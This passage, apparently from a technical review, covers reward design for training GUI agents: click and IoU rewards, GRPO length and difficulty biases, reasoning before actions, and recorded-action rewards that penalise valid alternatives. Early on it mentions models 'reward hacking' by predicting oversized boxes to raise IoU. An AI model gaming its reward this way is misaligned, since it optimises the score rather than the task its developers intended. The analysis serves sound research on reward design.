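IoU instead favours boxes that are too large. Box A, half as wide and half as high as Save, has an IoU of 0.25. A centred box of 150 by 60 pixels has an area of 9,000 and an IoU of 4,000 / 9,000 = 0.44. Each edge is off by the same number of pixels in both boxes, but the larger box scores much better. A model that is unsure of an element's edges therefore scores higher by guessing too large than too small.

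Zhou and colleagues call both trends reward hacking. That seems right for IoU, where the score rises while the clicks get worse. It is less convincing for hits, because a small box in the middle of the button produces a good click. The lost overlap matters only if something else uses the box, as in *GUI-C²* and the system of Pei and colleagues, which zoom in when the predicted box is small. IoU training also does not always reduce accuracy, and it added nine points in the comparison by Kang and colleagues.

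Adding the hit and IoU rewards together did not reliably balance them, since one could still dominate training. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a third reward. For each edge of the box, they take 1 minus the distance between the predicted and true edges, as a fraction of the screen's width or height. With c₁ to c₄ for the four results, the reward is their harmonic mean:

box reward = 4 / (1/c₁ + 1/c₂ + 1/c₃ + 1/c₄)

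On a screen of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, the four boxes from the previous section score as follows.

| Box | Hit | IoU | Box reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: small, centred | 1 | 0.25 | 0.982 |
| B: too wide, misses | 0 | 0.45 | 0.967 |
| C: right size, near miss | 0 | 0.29 | 0.972 |
| D: right size, far miss | 0 | 0 | 0.338 |

This reward measures how far a box's edges are from the target's edges, so it limits size only indirectly, although Zhou and colleagues describe it as a reward for matching the target's size. Box C is exactly the right size but scores slightly less than box A, which has half the width and height.

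When Zhou and colleagues used the box reward alone, the model failed to answer in the correct format. They suspect the reward fails because it gives credit even to very poor predictions, such as the 0.338 for box D. The scores for the hit and the two near misses also barely differ. In a GRPO group of A, B and C, dividing by the standard deviation would turn the 0.015 between A and B into a gap of about 2.4 in advantage, so tiny differences in the box edges would drive training. This could explain bad clicks, but it is less clear why it would break the format, and Zhou and colleagues do not test their explanation.

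Their final reward is

reward = hit + 0.25 × IoU + 0.125 × box reward

A box that misses has an IoU below 0.5, so its reward is at most 0.25, while the reward for every hit is at least 1. In training, adding the box reward improved accuracy and IoU, and brought the boxes closer to the true size.

In *GTA1*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) ask whether a grounding model needs a box reward or explicit reasoning. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a click reward, then added an IoU reward, a format reward for reasoning before the answer, or both. OSWorld-G, the third test in the table, measures grounding on Linux desktops.

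| Rewards | ScreenSpot-Pro | ScreenSpot-v2 | OSWorld-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 50.1% | 92.4% | 67.7% |
| Click and reasoning format | 46.9% | 93.2% | 67.0% |
| Click and IoU | 42.2% | 89.2% | 59.2% |
| All three | 44.5% | 89.3% | 59.9% |

Results were much worse with the IoU reward. The starting model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, already scored 42.0%, 89.7% and 64.2% on these tests, so training with click and IoU rewards gained almost nothing on the first and lost five points on the last. The paper does not give the weight of the IoU term, and the model also has to output a box to earn it, so the harm could come from either the reward or the longer output. GUI-G1 reached 90.3% on ScreenSpot with a small IoU term, which suggests that such a term need not do serious harm. But there is little reason to include one if the agent only needs to click.

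### Length and difficulty biases in GRPO

Zhou and colleagues found a second set of side effects in GRPO's formula. The original formula averages the training signal over the tokens in each answer, so the same advantage has more effect per token in a short answer than in a long one.

In the earlier group of four clicks, the hit had an advantage of +1.73 and each miss −0.58. Dividing by the length of the answer gives the signal per token:

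| Answer | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Hit | +0.087 | +0.017 |
| Miss | −0.029 | −0.006 |

GRPO therefore reinforces short right answers most strongly and penalises long wrong answers most weakly. Zhou and colleagues saw right answers become shorter and wrong answers longer during training, so a model could end up writing longer answers on the screens where it is already failing.

They correct this with a method from earlier work on language models, dividing by a constant, the maximum answer length, instead of each answer's own length. *POINTS-GUI-G* (2026), a later grounding recipe with a click reward, divides by the total number of tokens in the group, which also gives every token in a group equal weight regardless of answer length.

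The difficulty bias concerns which examples have the most influence. Dividing by the standard deviation can shift attention towards easy or hard examples, regardless of which ones the model most needs to learn. Zhou and colleagues want the hard ones to count for more, and they use the target's size as a stand-in for difficulty. They define relative size as the target's width plus height, divided by the screen's width plus height. They then multiply each example's training objective by

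weight = 0.5 + (1/size − lowest 1/size) / (highest 1/size − lowest 1/size)

The largest target in the dataset gets a weight of 0.5 and the smallest gets 1.5. Suppose relative sizes run from 0.02 to 0.5. Save has a relative size of 140 / 2,000 = 0.07 on the 1,000-by-1,000 screen, so it gets 0.76. A target with a relative size of 0.25 gets 0.54. Because the formula uses the inverse of size, the extra weight goes mostly to the very smallest targets.

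Average accuracy on ScreenSpot was 82.3% with standard GRPO, 83.2% with the length correction and 83.3% with difficulty weights. Each gain is only about a dozen of the test's 1,272 instructions, which is weak evidence for either correction. With the weights, accuracy on web icons rose more, from 68.4% to 73.8%, and these are the kind of target the weights should help with. The weights also reduced the share of silent groups among hard examples.

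A target's size is a reasonable guide to how hard it is to find, but a poor one to how hard it is to choose correctly. Save and Cancel buttons of the same size get the same weight, even if the agent's only difficulty is deciding which one the task requires.

### Reasoning before a click

Zhou and colleagues tested InfiGUI-R1, which reasons before it answers, and found that its accuracy on ScreenSpot fell as its reasoning got longer, more so for text targets than for icons. Accuracy rose with the number of image tokens, the units into which the model divides a screenshot. Among screenshots with similar numbers of image tokens, accuracy was lower when the instruction and reasoning were longer relative to the image.

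GUI-G1 concludes that finding an element is more like recognising a familiar pattern than solving a problem, and it removes the reasoning from its model's answers. Those answers average 37 to 39 tokens, compared with 107 to 114 for InfiGUI-R1. GUI-G1 scored 90.3% on ScreenSpot after training on 17,000 examples, and InfiGUI-R1 scored 87.5% after training on 32,000. The two models also differ in rewards, training data and algorithm, so we can't determine from these scores how much removing the reasoning helped.

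Yang, Wu and colleagues found the same decline on ScreenSpot-v2 while developing their agent, GUI-Libra. They sampled answers from models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and grouped the answers by length into 30-token bands. Longer answers were less accurate, both before and after supervised fine-tuning on reasoning. The fine-tuned models also produced many more answers longer than 250 tokens, which were especially inaccurate.

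These correlations have an obvious weakness. A model may write more when the target is hard to find, so long answers would fail more often even if the reasoning did no harm. A better test is to give one model the same instructions twice, once asking for reasoning and once asking for a direct answer. Yang, Wu and colleagues report this comparison for several stages of training:

| Model on ScreenSpot-v2 | Direct answer | With reasoning |
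|---|---|---|
| 3B, supervised on both kinds of answer | 79.4% | 73.8% |
| 3B, with extra weight on actions | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| 3B, after reinforcement learning | 83.2% | 83.4% |
| 7B, supervised on both kinds of answer | 85.6% | 81.4% |
| 7B, with extra weight on actions | 86.8% | 83.4% |
| 7B, after reinforcement learning | 88.5% | 89.3% |

Before reinforcement learning, asking the 3-billion-parameter model to reason lowered its score by about five points, so the decline is not just an effect of hard screens. Length alone can't be causing the errors, because the drop disappeared after reinforcement learning even though the model's reasoned answers still averaged 206 tokens, compared with 59 for direct ones.

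Part of the problem is that supervised fine-tuning normally gives every token of the recorded answer equal weight. The reasoning in GUI-Libra's data averages 210 tokens per step, while the coordinates take up only a few. If an answer has 200 reasoning tokens, 40 action tokens and 10 coordinate tokens, the coordinates make up 4% of what the model learns to reproduce. Yang, Wu and colleagues gave action tokens twice the normal weight and coordinates four times, which raises the coordinates' share to 12.5% in this example. They also mixed in direct answers without reasoning. These changes improved grounding both with and without reasoning, but answers with reasoning still scored several points lower until the reinforcement learning stage.

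In the GTA1 results, reasoning had a less dramatic effect on a model trained by reinforcement learning from the start. Adding the reasoning format to the click reward lowered accuracy by 3.2 points on ScreenSpot-Pro and 0.7 on OSWorld-G, but raised it by 0.8 on ScreenSpot-v2. Yang, Li and colleagues also found that models trained with and without reasoning often succeeded on different examples, which they attributed to unstable training. For ordinary grounding, reasoning seems unnecessary and sometimes harmful.

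Reasoning can be more useful when the instruction takes some working out. *GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) compared direct instructions, such as "click the Submit button", with relational ones, such as "click the button above X", on 390 web examples. It tested three 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-VL, UI-TARS-1.5 and GTA1. Without reasoning, UI-TARS-1.5 scored 63.3 points lower on relational instructions than on direct ones. With reasoning, the gap was 48.7 points.

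GTA1 was trained from UI-TARS-1.5 with a click reward. On relational instructions, it scored 65.8%, compared with 35.0% for UI-TARS-1.5, averaged over answers with and without reasoning. So a click reward can improve more than click precision. But asking GTA1 to reason made it worse in every condition, including on relational instructions, where reasoning helped both of the other models.

Wang, Sikka and colleagues leave open whether the click reward caused this or whether GTA1 lost the ability to use reasoning because it was trained to output only coordinates. The prompt may also have contributed, because GTA1 has no reasoning prompt of its own and they adapted the one for UI-TARS-1.5. A fair test would be to train two models with the same click reward, one with reasoning and one without, and then give both the relational instructions.

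### What an agent loses without reasoning

Removing reasoning is much riskier when the agent has to choose the action as well as find the button. Yang, Wu and colleagues tested this with the 3-billion-parameter GUI-Libra by comparing the normal agent with one trained and run without reasoning, and with one trained with reasoning but run without it.

| Test | Reasoning throughout | Removed only when acting | No reasoning at all |
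|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal-Mind2Web, step accuracy | 42.7% | 42.5% | 43.4% |
| AndroidControl, high-level, step accuracy | 55.8% | 52.0% | 48.7% |
| AndroidControl, low-level, step accuracy | 89.5% | 88.2% | 85.2% |
| AndroidWorld, task success | 25.2% | 18.3% | 12.2% |

Yang, Wu and colleagues use corrected labels for both AndroidControl and Multimodal-Mind2Web, a set of recorded web tasks. Removing all reasoning slightly improved the score on the web steps but lowered the AndroidControl score by four to seven points. On AndroidWorld, which measures success on whole tasks, it cut the success rate by more than half. Testing only on the web steps would therefore have missed the benefit of reasoning.

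The AndroidWorld percentages in this comparison fit a set of 115 tasks, which would mean 29 completed tasks with reasoning and 14 without. That difference is too large to attribute to a few lucky tasks, though repeated training runs would give stronger evidence. The middle column suggests that reasoning helped both during training and while acting. When neither agent reasoned while acting, the one trained with reasoning completed more tasks, and it did better still when it could reason. The first of these gains is only about eight tasks, so its exact size is uncertain.

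Yang, Li and colleagues found a smaller effect in the same direction. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on AndroidControl with and without reasoning. The two versions had similar grounding accuracy on AndroidControl's test data, but reasoning raised AndroidWorld success from 39% to 44%. They suggest that reasoning helps when the model's input includes the overall goal and past actions, rather than just a description of a button.

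The decision to leave reasoning out of GTA1 is easier to understand given that GTA1 is only the grounding half of a two-part system. A separate planner, such as OpenAI's o3, proposes several next actions, and a judge model picks one. If the chosen action is a click, GTA1 finds the place on the screen. The 7-billion-parameter GTA1 reached 45.2% on OSWorld with o3 as its planner. Because the planner was doing the reasoning, that result doesn't show that an agent can do without it.

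The right amount of reasoning is harder to set when a single model must handle both grounding and general agent tasks. Lian and colleagues found that UI-AGILE grounded slightly better without reasoning but did significantly worse on general agent tasks. With elaborate reasoning, it did better on agent tasks but grounded worse, and training took twice as long. As a compromise, they reward reasoning of moderate length, but only on grounding examples where the click hits. The reward falls smoothly to zero outside the preferred range. Reasoning length is unrestricted on examples of other actions.

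Reasoning does not always improve single steps in navigation either. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares models with reasoning on and off across recorded phone tasks. On GUI-Odyssey, a set of tasks that often involve several apps, turning reasoning off raised the step accuracy of MiMo-VL-7B-SFT from 56.6% to 70.3%. Other models usually did better without reasoning too, though a few did better with it on one Chinese dataset.

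To find out why, Qu and colleagues sampled 512 answers for each of 3,438 steps. Reasoning made the models try a wider range of actions, which helped on steps where they had been unreliable but hurt on steps they had consistently got right. Reasoning therefore lowered overall accuracy when the models had one attempt per step, but they solved more steps with it when any of eight attempts could be right.

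This is one explanation for why reasoning can seem to hurt on recorded steps but help in a live task. Most taps in a familiar app are easy, and extra reasoning mainly adds chances to get them wrong. A task can still fail at the one unfamiliar screen where reasoning would have helped. But eight attempts on a phone differ from eight attempts at a recorded screen, because a wrong tap on a phone changes what the agent sees next.

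Reasoning also helps only if the action follows from it, and a location reward does nothing to discourage a mismatch between the two. Qu and colleagues used other models to judge whether the action matched the reasoning in 10,000 answers from the agent GUI-Owl-7B. In about a quarter, it did not. Only 18.3% of the mismatched actions were right, compared with 73.7% of the matching ones. Hard screens could cause both the mismatch and the error, so these figures don't prove that better-matched reasoning would fix the actions.

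### Training one model to find and choose

Yang, Wu and colleagues tested how extra training in locating screen elements affects a navigation agent. GUI-Libra's usual reinforcement learning uses 40,000 recorded steps from multi-step tasks. They added 20,000 grounding examples from GTA1's training data, each pairing a description of an element with a click as the correct action.

| Test | 4B, usual data | 4B, with grounding data | 8B, usual data | 8B, with grounding data |
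|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-v2 | 92.3% | 94.6% | 90.7% | 94.8% |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 54.3% | 61.4% | 54.1% | 59.9% |
| Multimodal-Mind2Web | 49.1% | 43.9% | 50.3% | 49.5% |
| AndroidControl, high-level | 59.8% | 61.3% | 65.6% | 61.7% |
| AndroidControl, low-level | 87.7% | 84.9% | 88.7% | 86.4% |

The grounding gains are clear, including 7.1 points on ScreenSpot-Pro for the 4-billion-parameter model, but the same model lost 5.2 points on Multimodal-Mind2Web. On AndroidControl, it gained 1.5 points with high-level instructions and lost 2.8 with low-level ones. Yang, Wu and colleagues see a trade-off between locating elements and reasoning about what to do.

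The navigation results are too mixed to establish how large that trade-off is. This version of AndroidControl has only 398 examples, so the 1.5-point gain is about six steps. The large loss on web tasks almost disappears in the 8-billion-parameter model, which instead loses 3.9 points on high-level AndroidControl. Low-level instructions require little planning, so weaker reasoning is unlikely to explain the losses there. The right answer in every new example was a click, and a third of the training data now rewarded clicking regardless of the wider task. That could have made the models too likely to click when they should have typed or scrolled. Neither mixed model has a reported AndroidWorld score, so the effect on completing whole tasks is unknown.

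A recipe tuned for location can remove reasoning that navigation needs, as the drop from 25.2% to 12.2% on AndroidWorld shows. But the 3-billion-parameter GUI-Libra grounds as well with reasoning (83.4%) as without it (83.2%), so grounding and reasoning don't have to conflict. Its reinforcement learning used the same point-in-box check as GTA1's, with no separate grounding examples. Unlike GTA1, GUI-Libra had to reason about the task and choose the right type of action before its click location could be rewarded.

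## Correct actions that the reward counts as wrong

A click reward accepts clicks in one box, and a step reward accepts one recorded action. Screens often offer several ways to do the same thing, so an agent can act correctly and still score 0. For example:

- A list of code changes has the author's name on every row, and each copy opens the same profile. The annotated box surrounds only one of them.
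- A form has a checkbox with a label beside it. Clicking the label ticks the checkbox, but the annotated box covers only the small square.
- A phone's owner asks for dark mode. The agent can tap Display in the settings list, or tap the search icon and type "display". Both routes lead to the same page, but the recording contains only the tap on Display.

Yang, Wu and colleagues, who trained GUI-Libra, call this kind of reward partially verifiable. They write A\*(s) for the set of valid actions on screen s, meaning those that correctly advance the task, and ã(s) for the one action in that set that the recording contains. The reward for an action a is

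reward = 1 if a = ã(s), otherwise 0

A reward of 1 means that the action is valid, but an action that gets 0 may also be valid, because 0 means only that it differs from the recording. In the dark-mode task, a correct tap on the search icon gets the same 0 as an incorrect tap on Wi-Fi.

The definition assumes that the recorded action is valid, but Yang, Wu and colleagues found wrong action types or coordinates in roughly 20% of AndroidControl, so on some of its screens even a reward of 1 does not reliably indicate a correct action.

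A looser match still counts some correct actions as wrong. The training method in *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (October 2026) compares each action with a single expert action. It accepts clicks that differ from the expert's by up to 5% of the screen's width and height, and it accepts any typed text if the expert also typed something. This rule still rejects a click on the search icon, and it gives full credit for typing the wrong words.

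### Judging a click by its outcome

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Click, Wrong Box*, measured how often the click reward rejects a correct click. They count a click as correct if it has the same outcome as clicking the annotated target. To find the outcome, they built a probe that carries out the click in a real browser:

1. The probe moves the pointer to the chosen point, waits 120 milliseconds and records the state of the page.
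2. It clicks, gives the page up to about two seconds to respond, and records the state again.
3. It assigns the click the first outcome that applies from a fixed list: opening another page, opening a new window, sending a request that could change data on the server, opening a dialog, visibly changing the page, or doing nothing.
4. It blocks page loads and data changes before they go through, and reloads the page after any click that had an effect, so every click starts from the same state.

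Yuan and colleagues call the resulting record a fingerprint. It includes details such as the address a link would open, so two links to the same profile have the same fingerprint.

Yuan and colleagues ran the probe on their own copies of Gitea, a site for hosting code, and Django Oscar, an online shop. They clicked about 1,000 points on each of 94 Gitea pages and about 700 on each of 56 Oscar pages. For 17.7% of Gitea's working targets and 31.2% of Oscar's, the annotated box did not match the area that produced the right outcome, usually because two elements did the same thing. For example, a product's picture and title might both open its page.

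The fingerprints are highly repeatable, but they can miss important differences between actions. Yuan and colleagues checked 30 mismatches and found that 28 were genuine. In one of the other two, the Delete links for three labels opened the same confirmation dialog, so the probe treated the links as equivalent. An agent that clicked the wrong link and confirmed would have deleted the wrong label.

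### How many of the misses were correct

Yuan and colleagues then gave thousands of instructions on these pages to three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and carried out the clicks the models chose.

| Site and model | Accuracy by box | Accuracy by outcome | Share of rejected clicks with the right outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gitea, UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 82.3% | 84.3% | 20.5% |
| Gitea, GTA1-7B | 81.1% | 83.2% | 19.9% |
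| Gitea, Qwen3-VL-8B | 79.7% | 81.9% | 17.6% |
| Oscar, UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 91.3% | 93.0% | 34.0% |
| Oscar, GTA1-7B | 90.1% | 92.6% | 38.1% |
| Oscar, Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.3% | 92.3% | 29.7% |

About one in five rejected clicks on Gitea, and one in three on Oscar, did what the instruction asked. The rise in accuracy probably understates how often correct clicks are rejected. For UI-Venus on Gitea, 130 rejected clicks were correct, which is 3.6% of the 3,586 instructions, but accuracy rose by only 2.0 points because some clicks inside the box failed to reproduce the expected outcome. Clicks on the exact centre of the box also failed on 1.9% of instructions, so small changes in the test environment, rather than bad clicks, probably caused most of these failures.

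The wording of the instructions could have inflated the shares, because each instruction named an element by its text, as in "Click the link" followed by the link's words. If four links have the same words, the model can't know which one the annotation marks. On 193 Gitea instructions of this kind, the models scored 28.5% to 35.2% by box and 90.7% to 100% by outcome.

To test this, Yuan and colleagues had a language model rewrite every instruction as something a user might ask. For example, "Click the link '1.25.0'" became "Go to the admin configuration ...". This made the task harder, and accuracy by box fell by 10 to 16 points. Of the rejected clicks, 14.3% on Gitea and 34.8% on Oscar still had the right outcome. These shares are approximate because about a tenth of the rewritten instructions were unfit, but the effect doesn't depend on repeated link text.

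ScreenSpot-v2 contains only screenshots, so nobody can test what a click does. Yuan and colleagues judged 360 clicks scored as misses by eye, without knowing which of 11 models had made each one. Two independent reviewers checked 60 of these judgments and largely agreed. Excluding undecided clicks, 14.4% of the misses on web pages were judged correct, compared with 1.0% on phones and 0.9% on desktops. Web pages often repeat a link or attach a clickable label to a control, while a button in a phone or desktop app usually has a single clickable area.

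Yang, Wu and colleagues treat grounding as a nearly ideal case for a verifiable reward, because one box seems to be enough to check whether an answer is right. These results support that view for phone and desktop apps, but not for the web.

Even on the web, most misses are real mistakes. *ConClick* (2026) examined ten models on five datasets and found that most wrong clicks landed on another element, and that different models repeatedly chose the same wrong one. According to Yuan and colleagues, it used a vision-language model as the judge and estimated that at most 6% of these clicks were valid alternatives.

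In the ScreenSpot-v2 audit, the strongest models had the highest share of misses that were actually correct clicks. The share was 20.6% for misses by the three 7-to-8-billion-parameter models and 2.9% for misses made only by 3-billion-parameter models. Stronger models make fewer real mistakes, so correct clicks that fall outside the target box make up more of their misses.

This matters because the best scores are so close together. Yuan and colleagues correct a model's score as follows:

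corrected accuracy = accuracy + error rate × share of misses that were correct

GTA1-7B scored 93.4%, but 8 of the 30 misses that could be judged were actually correct, so its corrected accuracy is 93.4 + 6.6 × 8/30 = 95.2%. Across the 11 models, the correction raises accuracy by 0.2 to 1.8 points. In 58 published comparisons between a new model and the strongest earlier model of its size, the median gap was 1.15 points.

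The rankings stay largely the same after the correction because every model's score goes up. UI-Venus's lead over GTA1 shrinks from 2.9 points to 1.7. Three pairs of closely matched models switch places, but the samples are too small to show which model in each pair is better.

Random variation between training runs is just as large. Retraining the same model with a different random seed changed its ScreenSpot-v2 score by up to 2.6 points. None of the 29 papers that Yuan and colleagues surveyed reported this variation for ScreenSpot-v2. A one-point gap between two models trained once each with different location rewards could therefore easily be due to chance.

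### Crediting equivalent clicks in training

If the click reward rejects correct clicks, accepting them should give a better training signal. Yuan and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 1,589 Gitea instructions, with eight answers per instruction. They compared three versions of the reward. The first was the ordinary box reward. The second also rewarded clicks on any element that had the same outcome in the probe. The third combined the box reward with GUI-Libra's KL penalty and weaker penalty for unmatched actions. They trained each version with three seeds and tested it on Gitea pages with new layouts, Oscar, ScreenSpot-v2 and recorded web steps from Mind2Web.

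| Average of three seeds | Gitea, by outcome | Oscar, by outcome | ScreenSpot-v2, by box | Mind2Web, by box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78.4% | 91.0% | 75.0% | 83.7% |
| Box reward | 85.2% | 89.6% | 80.5% | 86.5% |
| Outcome reward | 85.0% | 89.7% | 80.4% | 86.7% |
| Box reward with GUI-Libra's additions | 84.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% | 86.7% |

Crediting the equivalent clicks did not consistently improve results. On ScreenSpot-v2, the model trained with the outcome reward scored 1.4 points higher with one seed and 1.4 points lower with another, and both differences passed a standard significance test. A paper that ran only one of these seeds could have reported a significant gain or a significant loss, depending on the seed.

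The test could show only a small benefit, though. Only 313 of the training instructions, about a fifth, had an equivalent element. The new Gitea pages included 96 instructions that matched several elements with the same outcome, and the untrained model already reached the right outcome on 92% of them. After training, every model reached the right outcome on all 96, whichever reward was used, while clicking the annotated element only 27% to 29% of the time. The box reward had not taught the models to prefer the annotated element, probably because nothing in the instruction distinguished it from the others.

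Yuan and colleagues conclude that benchmarks need the correction and that its value in training is unproven for a model of this size. That seems right for single clicks, since an agent loses nothing by learning to click either of two links that open the same page. Two routes through an app are different, because each leads to a different next screen and requires a different next action.

### Several valid next steps

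Im, Jo and colleagues (2025) estimated in *MobiBench* how often a phone task offers more than one valid action. They took 508 recorded tasks from 66 apps, had two language models suggest valid actions for every screen, and asked 27 people to add missing actions and remove wrong ones. Three annotators then checked each step and decided by majority vote. The final set has 12,339 valid actions for 4,173 screens, an average of 2.95 per step. To book a flight, for instance, an agent could tap a search button, type a destination into the search bar or choose a shortcut for exploring trips.

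Im and colleagues' estimate that scoring against a single recording has up to a 66% chance of penalising a valid action assumes that agents choose among the valid actions at random. They don't, because some choices are much more obvious than others. On AndroidWorld tasks with 5 to 11 steps, scoring an agent against a single recorded path passed 20.8% of the tasks, while human judges passed 31.5%. If single-path scoring had rejected two-thirds of the agent's valid actions, it would have passed almost none of these tasks.

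The effect on whole tasks is still large, because one rejected step fails the task. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, completed 32.3% of all the tasks when humans judged it, but only 16.2% when it was scored against the single recorded path. On tasks of at least 12 steps, the figures were 24.5% and 0%.

Accepting every annotated action raised the overall score to 34.0%, close to the human figure. The two scores were much further apart on the 16 tasks with the most crowded screens, where MobiBench passed 47.9% and the human judges passed 17.4%. After each valid action, MobiBench shows the agent the next screen of the recorded path, even if the agent chose a different route. An agent that starts a long detour is therefore back on the short path at the next step.

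### How training squeezes out the second route

In the dark-mode task, suppose the model samples eight answers on the settings screen, four that tap Display and four that tap the search icon. All eight could lead to dark mode, but only the taps on Display match the recording. With GRPO and all-or-nothing scoring, the taps on Display get an advantage of +1 and the taps on the search icon get −1, so training shifts the model towards tapping Display.

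Later, seven of the eight answers tap Display and get +0.38 each, while the one that taps the search icon gets −2.65. GRPO penalises each attempt at the second route more strongly as that route becomes rarer.

Training on several right answers should prevent this. Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *LiteGUI*, tested it with Qwen3-VL-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters. Annotators had listed several valid actions for many recorded desktop screens, such as double-clicking a file or selecting it and then pressing Enter. The reward compares the model's action with every action on the list and keeps the highest score:

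reward = max over valid actions a\* of match(action, a\*)

Wu, Cai and colleagues first trained the model by distillation, in which a larger teacher model guides a smaller one's answers. They then applied GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, with either one valid answer per screen or several. The table gives averages over five runs. Lite-Bench, their own test, has 160 tasks on a live Ubuntu desktop.

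| Qwen3-VL-2B | OSWorld, task success | Lite-Bench, task success | ScreenSpot-Pro, click accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| After distillation | 11.6% | 55.9% | 42.5% |
| Then GRPO, one valid answer | 6.6% | 52.9% | 42.4% |
| Then GRPO, several valid answers | 11.8% | 60.6% | 42.7% |

The choice of reward barely affected grounding, as in the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, but strongly affected performance on whole tasks. Accepting only one answer reduced the model's successes on OSWorld by nearly half. This is the most direct evidence that rejecting valid actions can damage learning, though it comes from a very small model with low scores.

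Accepting several answers mostly avoided harm on OSWorld, where the score rose only 0.3 points over distillation alone, but it added 4.7 points on Lite-Bench.

The damage from accepting only one answer may also depend on what the model has already learned. When Wu, Cai and colleagues started from supervised fine-tuning instead of distillation, GRPO with one answer raised OSWorld success slightly, from 3.3% to 3.8%, and Lite-Bench success from 38.0% to 42.7%. Distillation had guided the model towards whichever valid action was closest to its own attempt, so the distilled model had probably learned more routes than the fine-tuned one and had more to lose when only one was rewarded.

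### Softening the penalty

Listing every valid action takes a lot of human work. Yang, Wu and colleagues avoid it with a method that needs only the recorded action. They leave positive advantages alone and shrink the negative ones, since an action that doesn't match the recording might still be valid. The factor depends on the share of the group's answers that match:

factor = min(λ₀ + κ × share that match, 1)

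For the 4-billion-parameter GUI-Libra, λ₀ is 0.5 and κ is 1.5. With eight answers per group, this gives:

| Answers that match | Advantage of a match | Advantage of any other answer | Factor | Other answers after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.69 | −0.26 |
| 2 of 8 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.88 | −0.51 |
| 3 of 8 | +1.29 | −0.77 | 1 | −0.77 |

The reasoning is that a model that usually matches the recording is probably wrong when it doesn't. If it rarely matches, a mismatch is more ambiguous, so the penalty should be smaller.

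But a model's answers may also differ from the recording because it hasn't learned what to do. If one of the eight answers taps Display, two tap the search icon and five tap Wi-Fi, the two valid search taps and the five mistaken Wi-Fi taps all get −0.26. The method weakens the penalty for valid actions and mistakes alike.

It has no effect when there are three or more matches. It therefore gives no protection in the dark-mode example, either at the start, when the model splits evenly between the two routes, or later, when the search route has become rare and gets −2.65.

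With the scaling, the 4-billion-parameter model completed 49 of the 115 AndroidWorld tasks used instead of 45, raising its success rate from 39.1% to 42.6%. Its success rate on WebArena-Lite-v2, a set of web tasks on locally hosted sites, rose from 22.2% to 24.4%. Its step accuracy on AndroidControl rose by 2.5 points with high-level instructions and fell by 1.3 points with low-level ones. Most of these results are improvements, but the four extra AndroidWorld tasks could easily be due to chance, and Yang, Wu and colleagues say the method is sensitive to its settings.

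For some of the other models, the chosen settings leave the method with almost no effect. The 3-billion-parameter model uses λ₀ = 0.9 and κ = 0.5, which gives a factor of 0.96 when one answer in eight matches and 1 when two or more do. The 7-billion-parameter model uses λ₀ = 1.4 and κ = −0.5. Among groups that contain both matching and non-matching answers, its factor differs from 1 only when seven answers match, and it is again 0.96.

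Yang, Wu and colleagues also tried shrinking every negative advantage by the same factor in the 3-billion-parameter model. AndroidWorld success was 19.1% with a factor of 0.75 and 20.0% with a factor of 0.9, compared with 25.2% for what they present as the adaptive method. However, all seven scores listed for the adaptive method are identical to those of a run that used no scaling, according to their description of the setup. If that is the same run, shrinking all the penalties was worse than leaving them unchanged. Most unmatched actions are presumably real mistakes, and the model needs to learn from them.

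The third version in the training test by Yuan and colleagues was meant to include this method. GUI-Libra lists values for λ₀ and κ in its appendix, but Yuan and colleagues report that it gives none, and they set both to 0.5. With one match in eight, their choice gives a factor of 0.56, much lower than the 0.96 that Yang, Wu and colleagues used for a model of that size. The result is therefore not a close replication, and it concerns single clicks rather than the multi-step tasks the method was designed for.

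### What happens to a different plan

A score based on one recorded action can rise while an agent gets worse. Yang, Wu and colleagues give an example with made-up numbers, which fits the dark-mode task:

| | Taps Display (recorded) | Taps search (valid) | Taps something wrong | Step accuracy | Valid actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 20% | 70% | 10% | 20% | 90% |
| Second model | 40% | 10% | 50% | 40% | 50% |

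The second model has twice the step accuracy of the first but takes a valid action much less often. The reward gives a tap on the search icon no more credit than a wrong tap, so it does nothing to preserve the first model's good alternative. This is one reason Yang, Wu and colleagues keep the KL penalty.

Accepting several actions per screen fixes only part of this problem in offline training. Suppose the tap on the search icon also earns the reward. The agent would next have to type "display" and choose the right result, but the next screen in the recording is the Display page, because the recorded tap led there. The agent gets credit for starting the search route, but it can practice the rest only if another recording includes the search screen or if it trains online.

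## Whether rewards for single steps lead to finished tasks

If an agent takes the right action 95% of the time, its errors are independent, and it can't repair them, its chance of completing a 20-step task is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

| Step accuracy | Success over 6 steps | Success over 20 steps | Task length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 12% | 0.1% | 1.9 steps |
| 90% | 53% | 12% | 6.6 steps |
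| 95% | 74% | 36% | 13.5 steps |
| 99% | 94% | 82% | 69 steps |

The last column uses a formula from *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026). If ε is the chance of an error at each step, an agent completes a task with probability q when the task has this many steps:

n = log q / log(1 − ε) ≈ −log q / ε

Halving an agent's error rate per step roughly doubles the length of task it can manage. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this arithmetic to argue that once accuracy is high, a small gain per step makes much longer tasks feasible. Raising accuracy from 95% to 99% lets the agent manage tasks about five times as long. On this reasoning, a reward that makes each action slightly more accurate should help a great deal with long tasks.

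The assumptions are only approximately right for a phone. An agent can undo many wrong taps with the back button, which raises success above the figures in the table. But an error can also make the next step harder. Hu and colleagues describe how one wrong action takes an agent trained on recordings to screens and histories that its training data didn't contain. In the worst case, every later step then goes wrong. With a 5% chance of a first error at each step, such an agent would get an average of 7.8 steps wrong in a 20-step task, compared with 1 if errors didn't spread. In a 10-step task it would get 2.4 wrong, so doubling the task's length more than triples the number of wrong steps.

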